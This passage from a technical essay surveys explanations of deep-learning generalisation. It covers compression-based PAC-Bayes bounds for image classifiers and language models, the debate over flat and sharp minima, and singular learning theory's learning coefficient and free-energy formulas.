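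Later work used compressed files, which allow a guarantee for a single network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reports a non-vacuous bound for a network trained and compressed by a standard process, but calls the bound "far from tight". It estimates that the bound would be sharp if a network with 10% training error and 30% test error could fit into 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size it achieved. The formula above would give about 36% for such a network, which is consistent with this estimate.

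Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, got much smaller files by building compression into training. They fixed random starting weights and a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights, and trained only the network's position within that subspace. They then rounded the coordinates to a few distinct values and counted the bits needed to store them. More dimensions allow a better fit but need a bigger file, so they tried several sizes of subspace and added a few bits to the count used in the bound to cover the choice. Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes.

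| Dataset | Error bound, prior fixed in advance | Error bound, prior fitted to part of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 categories) | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Wilson cites the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 as a sign that such bounds can be surprisingly tight. But in their 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, argue that the figures in the right-hand column do not explain generalisation. To obtain those figures, they trained a network on part of the data, centred the prior on the result, and computed the bound from the remaining examples. They got the best bounds when they barely changed the network after the first stage, which kept the KL divergence close to zero. The bound is then essentially an ordinary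 test on held-out images, which does not explain why the first stage of training worked.

The relevant figure is therefore 58.2%. It clearly improves on the previous 90%, but it applies only to networks trained in a random slice. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues' Inception network, trained in the normal way, misclassified about 14% of new CIFAR-10 images.

### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its loss, in bits, is usually minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. This loss has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality requires one. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. They also treated each document as a single example, because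 the tokens within a document are not independent.

They trained a compressed version of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million weights, and guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token. Guessing gives 15.62. The measured loss on held-out text was 10.53, so the bound was only 15% too high. But the compressed model often produced ungrammatical text. The same architecture trained normally had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was a vacuous 70.76.

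Counting tokens instead of documents gives far more examples. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) did this with Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for dependent sequences. Their bound compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the text before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could use much larger files, so they took finished models and just rounded the weights.

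For Meta's LLaMA2-7B, with its seven billion weights rounded to about two bits each, a prior-weighted bound guarantees that at most 47.5% of the model's top guesses for the next token are wrong. In the formula, the penalty for file size is only about 6 percentage points, which suggests a measured error of around 40%. The bound covers a model that people use, although in a coarsely rounded form.

However, the guarantee does not extend to new passages. It limits the average loss if someone kept each context (the text preceding a token) in the data and redrew the token that follows. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are usually possible, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens by memory alone. They also calculated bounds for models that predict each token from counts of how often it followed the previous few tokens. The best of these bounds was 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6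 for GPT-2 small, so the guarantee reflects more than common word pairs.

On a fixed dataset, the evidence for finished models suggests that bounds get looser as models grow, contrary to Wilson's claim that recent bounds get tighter. In the token-level results, the bound rises from 7.61 bits for GPT-2 with 124 million weights to 10.47 with 774 million, and from 4.28 bits for LLaMA2-7B to more than 6 for LLaMA2-70B. The larger LLaMA model fits the data better, but its penalty on the error rate is about 20 points instead of 6. In the document-level study, the bound for compressed models improved slightly with size, from 12.12 bits to 12.01 across a sevenfold increase.

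His claim has better support when the data grow along with the model. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with computing power divided most efficiently between model size and data, which keeps the number of weights per token constant. With a fixed number of bits per weight, the penalty in the formula above would stay the same at every scale. They replaced the worst-case range of the loss with a term that depends on its variance. Both the variance and the harm from rounding the weights shrink as these models grow, so the bound on the gap shrinks too. They express the result as a scaling law for the gap.

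### Certifying a network and explaining it

Prior-weighted bounds guarantee a network's error less tightly than a test on held-out images, which needs only 10,000 images to guarantee the error of any network to within about 1 percentage point. The case for these bounds therefore has to rest on whether they help explain generalisation.

These bounds do explain some differences in generalisation. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the error bound was 100% for slices of every dimension. On the real images, convolutional networks compressed better than fully connected ones with the same number of weights, and this advantage disappeared when the pixels were scrambled. Using the whole training set at each step gave nearly the same bounds as using random batches (75.3% and 74.7% for one CIFAR-10 network), so the randomness of the batches does not seem essential to generalisation.

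Networks that fit noisy labels perfectly are a harder case. If 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels are replaced with random ones, a network that fits every label has to encode which labels changed and what they changed to. By Shannon's coding theorem, this takes at least 36,000 bits on average, whatever the prior. That alone puts the bound at about 50 percentage points, or about 40 with the sharpest version of the inequality. By contrast, Bartlett and colleagues proved that fitting the noise in linear regression can do almost no harm to predictions. Wilson says his preferred bounds characterise benign overfitting, which is true only in the loose sense that they separate structured labels from random ones.

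The larger gap in the explanation is that the bound assumes a compressible network without explaining why training should find one. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, assume this step away. They consider data labelled by a short program, such as one that checks whether a number is prime, and prove that such a program translates into a ReLU network with a short description. They then take the network with the shortest description that fits the sample. Its description is no longer than the translated program's, and few networks have descriptions that short, so it is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. In the prime example, if the sample is n numbers drawn at random from 1 to N, the probability that this network misclassifies a new number is at most of order (ln N)/n.

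This guarantee is impressive because nobody tells the network what a prime is. But nobody knows how to find the shortest network in practice, and the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent comes close. Wilson suggests that larger networks have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions, perhaps because such solutions fill more of the weight space. He calls the reason for this bias a fascinating open question, but explaining it is much of what his opponents mean by a theory of generalisation. Lotfi and colleagues claim only that compressible networks generalise, not that networks which generalise must be compressible.

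A tight bound can also fail to reflect how test error depends on the data. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) computed a standard PAC-Bayes measure for the same architecture on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The values were nearly identical, although the test errors clearly differed and fell at different rates with more data. A bound based on the marginal likelihood ranked the datasets correctly and reproduced the trends. This bound depends on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set, so it ignores how the network was trained. They calculated it with a Gaussian process, which leaves out feature learning. The result supports Wilson's claim that a prior over functions matters, but suggests that bounds computed from trained weights can be a poor way to measure its effect.

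### How tight a bound can be

Michael Gastpar and colleagues, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved limits on any bound that claims to be tight everywhere. Suppose a network's class shatters 100,000 photographs, and the training set contains 50,000 draws from them. Training returns a function h that fits the sample. Here are two ways this could have come about:

- The true labels are exactly those that h gives, and the algorithm returns h whenever it fits. The test error is zero.
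- Coin tosses decided the labels, and the algorithm picked h at random from the functions that fit. As in the earlier coin-toss example, its test error is at least about 25%.

A bound calculated only from h, the training set and the class gives the same number in both cases, so it must be off by at least 12.5 points in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that if such a bound is accurate for the simple algorithms in the first case, it fails for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in the second.

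An estimate of test error can be unreliable even when it takes the algorithm into account. A parity function reports whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns one of them has a test error of either 0% or 50%. With fewer examples than input bits, more than one parity function will fit the sample. Consider a learner that returns a function from some favoured group whenever one fits. It does well when the true function is in the group, but a favoured function will sometimes fit when the true function is outside it, and the sample alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart. If such a learner uses no randomness and has at least six examples, every estimate of its test error will, on some distributions, be off by at least 25 percentage points about a third of the time.

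Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that a bound may not need to be tight for every algorithm and distribution, since anyone can check how tight it is for a particular trained network. Wilson does not discuss their theorems, but he would probably make the same point in reply. He wants bounds that one can evaluate on a single network and dataset, and he argues that both real data and trained networks favour functions with short descriptions. In the first case above, h may be an arbitrary labelling of 100,000 photographs. A compression bound would be very loose for h even though h is correct, but Wilson could accept that as harmless if such labels rarely occur in nature.

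This reply is reasonable, but it makes the guarantee's usefulness depend on an assumption about the world, and Gastpar and colleagues ask for such assumptions to be made explicit. It also leaves open whether real networks are compressible enough. Under the sharper bound for functions with no training errors, a network that fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels would have to compress to about 1.3 kilobytes to guarantee a test error of at most 14%. Lotfi and colleagues doubt that their methods are close to the theoretical limit, but nobody has shown that such a short description exists.

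## Flat minima and the quadratic picture of the loss

Prior-weighted bounds give a good guarantee for a network with a short description, but they don't explain why training should find one. An older idea is that trained networks have short descriptions because the loss is flat around their weights. If the loss barely changes when a weight moves, the description doesn't have to specify that weight precisely. Researchers usually measure flatness with the Hessian, which also appears in the derivation of BIC.

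### Where BIC's penalty comes from

Let L(w) be the average, over the n training examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Let φ(w) be the prior density and d the number of weights. The marginal likelihood is then

Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

and −ln Z is the *free energy*, the quantity that BIC approximates. As n grows, the integrand concentrates around the best-fitting weights, w\*. The slope of the loss is zero there, so to second order

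L(w) ≈ L(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

where H is the Hessian at w\*. Putting this into the integral turns the integrand into a bell curve, a step known as the *Laplace approximation*. With a single weight and curvature h, the bell curve has standard deviation 1/sqrt(nh) and area sqrt(2π/(nh)). With d weights there is one such factor for each eigenvalue of H, and the product of the eigenvalues is det H. Hence

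−ln Z ≈ nL(w\*) + (d/2) ln n + ½ ln det H − (d/2) ln 2π − ln φ(w\*)

Only the first two terms grow with n, and dropping the others leaves BIC with its sign reversed. The penalty grows because four times as much data halves the range in which each weight still fits well, which adds ln 2 per weight to the free energy.

The derivation assumes that

- one setting of the weights fits best, and the prior gives it positive density;
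- H is invertible, so the loss curves upwards in every direction;
- n is large enough for the loss to be nearly quadratic across the whole bell curve.

A single zero eigenvalue would make ln det H minus infinity.

If two regular models have the same fit, prior density and number of weights, the flatter one has the smaller determinant in the formula, and so the lower free energy. Murfet and colleagues accept this argument for flatness in regular models. But the determinant term doesn't grow with n, so with enough data it matters less than the number of weights.

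### Flat minima and short descriptions

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. To measure one, they placed a box around the trained weights and extended each side as far as they could while barely changing the network's outputs. To describe a weight, one can repeatedly halve its interval of possible values until what remains fits inside the box, using one bit per halving. For weights between −1 and 1, a weight that can be off by 1/4 in either direction takes about 2 bits, while one that can be off by only 1/1024 takes about 10.

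They turned this into a training method that adds the number of bits to the training error as a penalty. In one test, networks learned to classify points in the plane from 200 noisy examples, and no method could have an error below 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way had errors 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this minimum, while ten trained with the penalty were 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The penalised networks used only one of their 20 hidden units, with a weight of 30 or −30 on the relevant input, so the method does more than keep weights small.

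The University of Maryland's *Understanding generalization through visualization* (2019) gives a second reason to prefer flat minima. Small changes to the weights shift the decision boundary. If these shifts don't change how any training point is classified, the boundary must lie some distance from the training points, as it does in a classifier with a wide margin.

Neither argument shows that ordinary training finds flat minima. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the usual explanation's assumption that flat minima generalise better from its assumption that gradient descent favours minima with large volumes around them, which tend to be flat.

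### Small and large batches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) provided the best-known evidence for both assumptions in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with small batches of 256 examples and again with large batches of a tenth of the training set, five times each. They defined sharpness as the largest rise in training loss they could find in a tiny box around the trained weights, as a percentage of one plus the loss at those weights.

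| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 9 | 925 |
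| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Training accuracy was at least 98% in every case. Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys but not wide ones. Even the sharp minima were steep in only a small share of directions, about 5% in their example.

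However, the two kinds of training differ in more than sharpness. With 50,000 examples, one pass through the data gives about 195 updates with small batches and 10 with large ones. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) also notes that small batches carry the weights farther from their starting point. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, later experiments traced the loss of accuracy to the smaller number of updates and removed it completely by adjusting that number. The survey also describes training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. So the table shows that sharpness and test error moved together when batch size changed, but not that one caused the other.

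### Counting the directions that the data determine

A single number for the steepest direction ignores all the others. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, returned to a measure that David MacKay had used for neural networks in 1992. The *effective dimensionality* of a Hessian with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … is

N_eff = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + z)

Here the Hessian is taken of the total loss, nL, and z can be read as one divided by the prior variance of a weight. In the quadratic picture, the data reduce the variance in direction i from 1/z to 1/(λ_i + z), and each term in the sum is the fraction of the prior variance that they remove. If z is 1 and the eigenvalues are 1,000, 100, 1, 0.01 and 0, the terms are about 1, 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 and 0, so the five weights count as about 2.5. A zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero whatever the other eigenvalues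 are, but it adds nothing to this sum.

Maddox and colleagues moved the weights of a 2,181-weight classifier a distance of about 10, half the length of the whole weight vector, within the 500 flattest directions. The classifier still labelled every point as before. Moving the weights only 0.1 in the three steepest directions changed its decision boundary substantially. Moving along the flat directions thus had no visible effect on predictions at new inputs either, which a flat training loss alone doesn't guarantee.

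They also widened a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-100. Once it was wide enough to fit the training data, widening it further lowered both its effective dimensionality and its test loss. This suggests that bigger networks can use fewer directions, and it offers a simple explanation of double descent. But they computed the measure for this network from only 100 eigenvalues, so it could never exceed 100. They also concede that the measure changes when the weights are rescaled, so they compare only models with the same parameterisation.

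### The same function, flat or sharp

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed how serious the rescaling problem is in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Suppose a network computes v · ReLU(ux) and is trained on one example, with input 1 and label 1. For positive u, the loss is ½(uv − 1)², so every pair of positive weights with uv = 1 fits perfectly. These pairs all give the same function and hence the same test error. At any of them, the Hessian has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²), and eigenvalues u² + v² and 0.

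| u | v | Largest eigenvalue | Loss after adding 0.1 to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 50 |

Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has arbitrarily sharp copies. With more layers, one can make many eigenvalues large at once. Measuring the volume of the flat region doesn't help, because that volume is infinite around every minimum. In the example, the region where uv is close to 1 extends infinitely along both axes. Anyone who reports a finite volume has therefore restricted the region in some way.

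Depth causes a related problem, which *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) illustrates with a product of L weights. If the product must equal 1, the flattest solution sets every weight to 1, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is L for the loss above. The flattest ten-layer version of the function is therefore five times as sharp as the flattest two-layer version of the same function.

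These results refute the claim that a sharp minimum must generalise badly. They don't show that gradient descent reaches the lopsided copies, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the minima found in practice to generalise well tended to be flatter. Dinh and colleagues also could not construct the same counterexample for Keskar and colleagues' second test, in which Keskar's group looked for steep directions only within random 100-dimensional slices. The large-batch solutions were sharper on that test too.

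Several repairs are possible. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that PAC-Bayes bounds depend on both sharpness and the length of the weight vector, and that simple rescalings which reduce one often increase the other. Adaptive sharpness, introduced by Kwon and colleagues in 2021, is measured by moving each weight in proportion to its size. Adding 10% to v makes uv equal to 1.1 in every row of the table, so all three copies are equally sharp by this measure. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes other measures that rescaling doesn't change, based on the Fisher information matrix.

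### Sharpness in modern networks

Once a measure of sharpness is unaffected by rescaling, experiments can test whether flatter networks generalise better. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this with adaptive sharpness on several large collections of networks. They looked for a strong relationship, in which sharpness and test error rise together, and a weaker one, in which the flattest models generalise well. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if flatter models tend to have lower test error.

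| Models | What varied in training | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, trained on ImageNet | Weight decay, dropout, image augmentation | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP (an image-and-text model), all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training and other settings | No useful prediction |
| 50 versions of BERT (a language model), fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
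| 200 ResNet-18s, trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation and other settings | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
| 200 vision transformers, trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | No strong positive correlation; −0.68 on one measure |

Some of these results are more relevant than others. Some of the most striking negative correlations, for CLIP, appeared on sketches and other images unlike the training data, so they don't concern ordinary test error. The BERT models all had nearly the same ordinary test error, so there was little difference for sharpness to predict. The ImageNet transformers had not fitted their training data completely, so their sharpness partly reflects the slope of the loss instead of its curvature. The CIFAR-10 experiments avoid all three problems, because they include only networks with at most 1% training error, and test error varies substantially across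 those networks, but they still support neither hypothesis. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation settings, flatter ones did generalise better, but the pattern disappeared when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared all the ResNets together.

Their explanation is that sharpness mostly tracks the learning rate, the size of each training step. Larger steps tend to lead to flatter minima, and they often improve generalisation when a ResNet is trained from scratch. But when a CLIP model is fine-tuned, larger steps can destroy useful features it learned from a much larger dataset, so the flatter model does worse on unusual images.

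A toy model shows why no single sharpness measure could work everywhere. It predicts Σ u_i v_i x_i, so its coefficients are β_i = u_i v_i. With suitable scaling, adaptive sharpness averaged over random perturbations is Σ |β_i|, while the worst-case version is the largest |β_i|. The sum is a good guide to generalisation if only a few of the true coefficients are nonzero, and the largest value is a better one if they are all of similar size. The right measure therefore depends on the data, and Andriushchenko and colleagues see little hope of identifying it for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

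Later work mostly agrees with them. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) again found that flatter fine-tuned CLIP models did worse on unusual images, although sharpness measured layer by layer was more informative. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) found that weight decay and data augmentation often lead to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex problems in which flat minima fail on new data and sharp ones generalise perfectly. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that a bound covering all minima below some level of sharpness becomes vacuous if that level is set too high.

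By contrast, *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation between generalisation and a measure based on how unevenly the Hessian's eigenvalues are distributed. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the worst loss in a small ball around the current weights, has also improved test accuracy across many architectures and datasets. Flatness may not explain this improvement, however, because Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM, too, often produces sharper minima.

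### Why the Hessian has exact zeros

In the two-weight example, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every solution. This happens whenever a curve of equally good weights passes through a minimum, because the loss has no curvature along it. Murfet and colleagues prove that a ReLU network's expected loss has a degenerate Hessian at every setting of the weights that gives the true function, unless all the weights and biases of the hidden units are zero. The Laplace approximation is therefore invalid at these settings.

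Rescaling gives only one flat direction per hidden unit. The network with one hidden layer that Zhang and colleagues trained has 1,209,866 weights and 512 hidden units, so rescaling accounts for 0.04% of its directions. Subtracting these directions from the parameter count would hardly change the network's BIC penalty.

Other flat directions exist only at particular weights. For example, when a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights and bias can change without affecting the network's output. In Zhang and colleagues' network, one such unit has 2,352 incoming weights and a bias. Now suppose two units have the same incoming weights, and their outgoing weights to some output are a and b. Only a + b matters for that output, so raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes nothing. If the two sum to zero at every output, the units cancel, and their incoming weights can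 change freely as long as they stay equal. According to *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, these symmetries are more interesting than rescaling because a network can form or break them during training.

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, also leaves the function unchanged. But the swapped network is usually a separate point in weight space, and the loss generally rises on the straight line between the two. The 512 units have about 10^1166 orderings, each with its own copy of the minimum. If each copy were an isolated quadratic bowl, together they would multiply Z by that number and lower the free energy by about 2,686, whatever the amount of data, and the penalty of (d/2) ln n would stay the same. Permutations therefore violate the assumption of a single best setting but have little effect on BIC, whereas a flat direction changes how the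 penalty grows with n.

### Adding a small constant

A common repair is to add a small number ε to every eigenvalue, which makes the Hessian invertible. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* calls this a "dirty, insidious practice". The first problem is that the free energy then depends on ε. Each flat direction adds ½ ln ε, so with 512 of them, reducing ε from 0.0001 to 0.000001 lowers the free energy by about 1,179, even though the model and data are the same.

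The penalty also still grows at the wrong rate because, with ε in place, the formula treats a flat direction as a very wide bell curve that narrows as data accumulate. For the two-weight network, it gives a penalty of ln n, or 10.8 for 50,000 examples. The data determine only how far the weights are from the curve uv = 1, not where they lie along it, so the correct penalty is ½ ln n, or 5.4.

Adding a fixed constant to the Hessian of the total loss, as a bell-shaped prior would, works better. The constant then matters less in the curved directions as n grows, and the flat directions stop adding to the penalty. Effective dimensionality uses z as this constant. Murfet and colleagues nevertheless object to measures based on the eigenvalues of a degenerate Hessian, partly because the number of curved directions matters more than how strongly they curve. Suppose one minimum has two curved directions,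 in which the loss rises as the square of the distance, and another has four, in which it rises only a hundredth as fast. Ignoring constant factors, the volume of weights with a loss within t of the minimum is t around the first and 10,000t² around the second. The second volume is larger only when t is above 0.0001. More data make the tolerance t smaller, so the minimum with fewer curved directions eventually has the larger volume, even though it is sharper.

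Murfet and colleagues also tested the Laplace approximation on small networks. It broke down numerically when they applied it to the last two layers. It also did very badly on the last layer alone, where they had expected it to be sound, so degeneracy may not be the only cause of the failure.

*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* says that small eigenvalues are still probably a useful proxy in practice for how well a particular model generalises, though less useful than exact zeros.

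Exact zeros can also be misleading, because a direction with no curvature need not be flat. If the loss is w⁴, its second derivative at the minimum is zero, but the data still confine w to a range that shrinks as n^(−1/4). The true penalty is ¼ ln n, while BIC gives ½ ln n and a count of non-zero eigenvalues gives zero. A similar problem arises where sets of solutions cross. Suppose a model predicts uvx and the right answer is always zero. Every point with u = 0 or v = 0 is a solution, and these two lines meet at the origin. All the second derivatives are zero there, but any step off the two lines raises the loss.

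## The view that degeneracy sets the effective complexity

Because the Hessian doesn't always reflect how tightly the data constrain the weights, singular learning theory uses volume instead of curvature. It considers the volume of weight space that fits the data within some tolerance of the best solution, and measures how fast that volume shrinks as the tolerance is reduced. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop the theory around 2001, and Murfet, Susan Wei and colleagues later argued for applying it to deep learning.

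According to *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, the central claim is that the singularities of the set of minima determine how a model learns and generalises. A singularity is a point where the set is not a smooth curve or surface, such as the point where two lines cross. On this view, a network with a million weights can behave like a much smaller one, because near a very degenerate solution most changes to the weights hardly affect what the network computes.

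### How fast the volume shrinks

Let L(w) now stand for the expected loss on fresh data, and L_n(w) for the average loss on the n training examples. If w\* is a best setting of the weights, the *excess loss* of any other setting is K(w) = L(w) − L(w\*). Let V(ε) be the volume of all the settings whose excess loss is below ε. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, explains that as ε approaches zero,

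V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and m, a whole number of at least 1, is its *multiplicity*. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many good settings remain even at a tight tolerance.

Consider two models, each with two weights between 0 and 1. The first has excess loss w₁² + w₂², a quadratic bowl. The second has excess loss (w₁w₂)², which is zero along both axes. Call a setting good if its excess loss is below ε = 0.0001. In the first model, the good settings fill a quarter of a disc of radius 0.01, with an area of about 0.00008. In the second, they are the points where w₁w₂ is below 0.01. These points lie near the axes and have an area of 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 0.056, which is about 700 times as large.

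| Excess loss | λ | m | Volume at ε = 0.0001 | Volume at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.00008 | 0.0000008 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0079 |

Making the tolerance 100 times smaller divides the first volume by 100 but the second by only about 7. The exponent of 1/2 alone would give a factor of 10, and the logarithm that comes with m = 2 reduces this to about 7.

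A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2 and m = 1, because the volume of a d-dimensional bowl is proportional to ε^(d/2). In a singular model λ is usually smaller. Murfet and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters near a solution, although it need not be a whole number. For example, if a model has a single weight w and excess loss w⁴, the volume is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the weight counts as half a parameter.

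If the excess loss is a sum of parts that depend on separate weights, its learning coefficient is the sum of theirs. If it is a product of such parts, its learning coefficient is the smallest of theirs. For example, w₁² and w₂² each have a coefficient of 1/2, so w₁² + w₂² has a coefficient of 1 and w₁²w₂² has a coefficient of 1/2.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ as the number of extra bits, approximately, needed to specify the good region when an already small tolerance is halved. This refines Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's idea that flat minima have short descriptions, because the description length now reflects the region's true shape instead of approximating it with a box. The paper also defines a local version of λ, which counts only the volume near a given solution. The global λ is the smallest local value among the best solutions.

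Rescaling the weights, which undermined the simplest measures of sharpness, has no effect on λ. Any smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, which changes c but not the exponent λ. For the network v · ReLU(ux), λ is 1/2 at every solution on the curve uv = 1, however sharp it is.

In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove that the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum (the number of curved directions) is at most 2λ. On the curve uv = 1, both numbers equal 1. At the crossing of the two lines, the rank is 0 but 2λ is 1, because the loss still rises in most directions, but more slowly than a quadratic. Effective dimensionality, which Maddox and colleagues used, cannot exceed the rank, so it also misses this part of the complexity.

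### Resolving a singularity

The volume is easy to calculate when the excess loss is a product of powers of the individual weights, and usually hard otherwise. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964 makes it possible to reduce the hard cases to easy ones. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, gives the version that the theory needs. If K is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, there is a map w = g(u) from new coordinates u to the weights such that, near each point,

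K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) × … × u_d^(2k_d)

and the map stretches volumes by u₁^(h₁) × … × u_d^(h_d), apart from a positive factor that doesn't matter. The learning coefficient is then the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) anywhere. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates that reach this value at the same point.

In the quadratic bowl, for instance, set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The excess loss becomes u²(1 + v²), where the second factor is always positive, and the map scales areas by a factor of |u|. So k = 1 and h = 1 for the coordinate u, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. This substitution replaces the single point at the bottom of the bowl with a line of points, one for each direction of approach. The crossing (w₁w₂)² is already a product of powers, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights. Each weight gives (0 + 1)/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Different maps can resolve the same singularity,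 but they all give the same λ and m.

### The free energy of a singular model

The volume formula leads almost directly to the free energy. After n examples, a setting whose excess loss is far above 1/n has made the data much less probable than the best setting has, so the posterior gives it little weight. What remains is roughly the region where the excess loss is below 1/n. The prior probability of that region is proportional to V(1/n), or n^(−λ) × (ln n)^(m−1), and minus the logarithm of this number is the penalty for complexity. Watanabe's theorem makes the argument exact for large n:

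free energy = nL_n(w\*) + λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n + terms that do not grow with n

The multiplicity term has a minus sign because a larger m means more volume and so a smaller penalty. When λ is d/2 and m is 1, the formula reduces to BIC with its sign reversed.

With 10,000 examples, the penalty is 9.2 for the quadratic bowl and 4.6 − ln 9.2, or about 2.4, for the crossing. Integrating exp(−nK) over the unit square and taking the negative log gives 9.5 for the bowl and 3.0 for the crossing, so the terms left out are small here. BIC gives both models a penalty of 9.2 because both have two weights.

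Murfet and colleagues apply this correction to deep learning. If λ is far below half the number of weights, a network with a poor BIC score can still give the data a high probability when its predictions are averaged over the prior. This answers the objection to BIC based on degeneracy, but it doesn't establish how small λ is for networks used in practice.

### A predicted test loss

The same coefficient appears in the theory's formulas for test loss. There are two natural ways to predict with a posterior. The *Bayes predictor* averages the predicted probabilities of all the networks, weighted by their posterior probability. The *Gibbs predictor* draws one network at random from the posterior and uses its predictions alone. Write L for L(w\*), the lowest expected loss that the model can reach. Leaving out terms that shrink faster than 1/n, the average losses on a fresh example are

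Bayes: L + λ/n

Gibbs: L + (λ + ν)/n

The number ν is the *singular fluctuation*. The log-probability that a network gives to a training example has a variance across the posterior. Half the sum of these variances over the training set, averaged over training sets, approaches ν as n grows. A large ν means that networks in the posterior give different probabilities to the same training examples. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) sets out a set of identities, which Watanabe named the equation of state, that connect the Bayes and Gibbs losses through ν.

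The Bayes formula follows from the free energy. The Bayes predictor gives the next example a probability equal to the marginal likelihood of n + 1 examples divided by that of n examples. Its expected loss is therefore the expected rise in free energy when one more example arrives. The first term of the free energy rises by L on average, and the λ ln n term rises by λ ln(n + 1) − λ ln n, which is about λ/n.

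The simplest regular case is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance. Here λ and ν are both 1/2. The Bayes predictor's excess loss is about 1/(2n), due to the error in the estimated mean. The Gibbs predictor's excess loss is 1/n, because its random draw from the posterior adds a second error of the same size.

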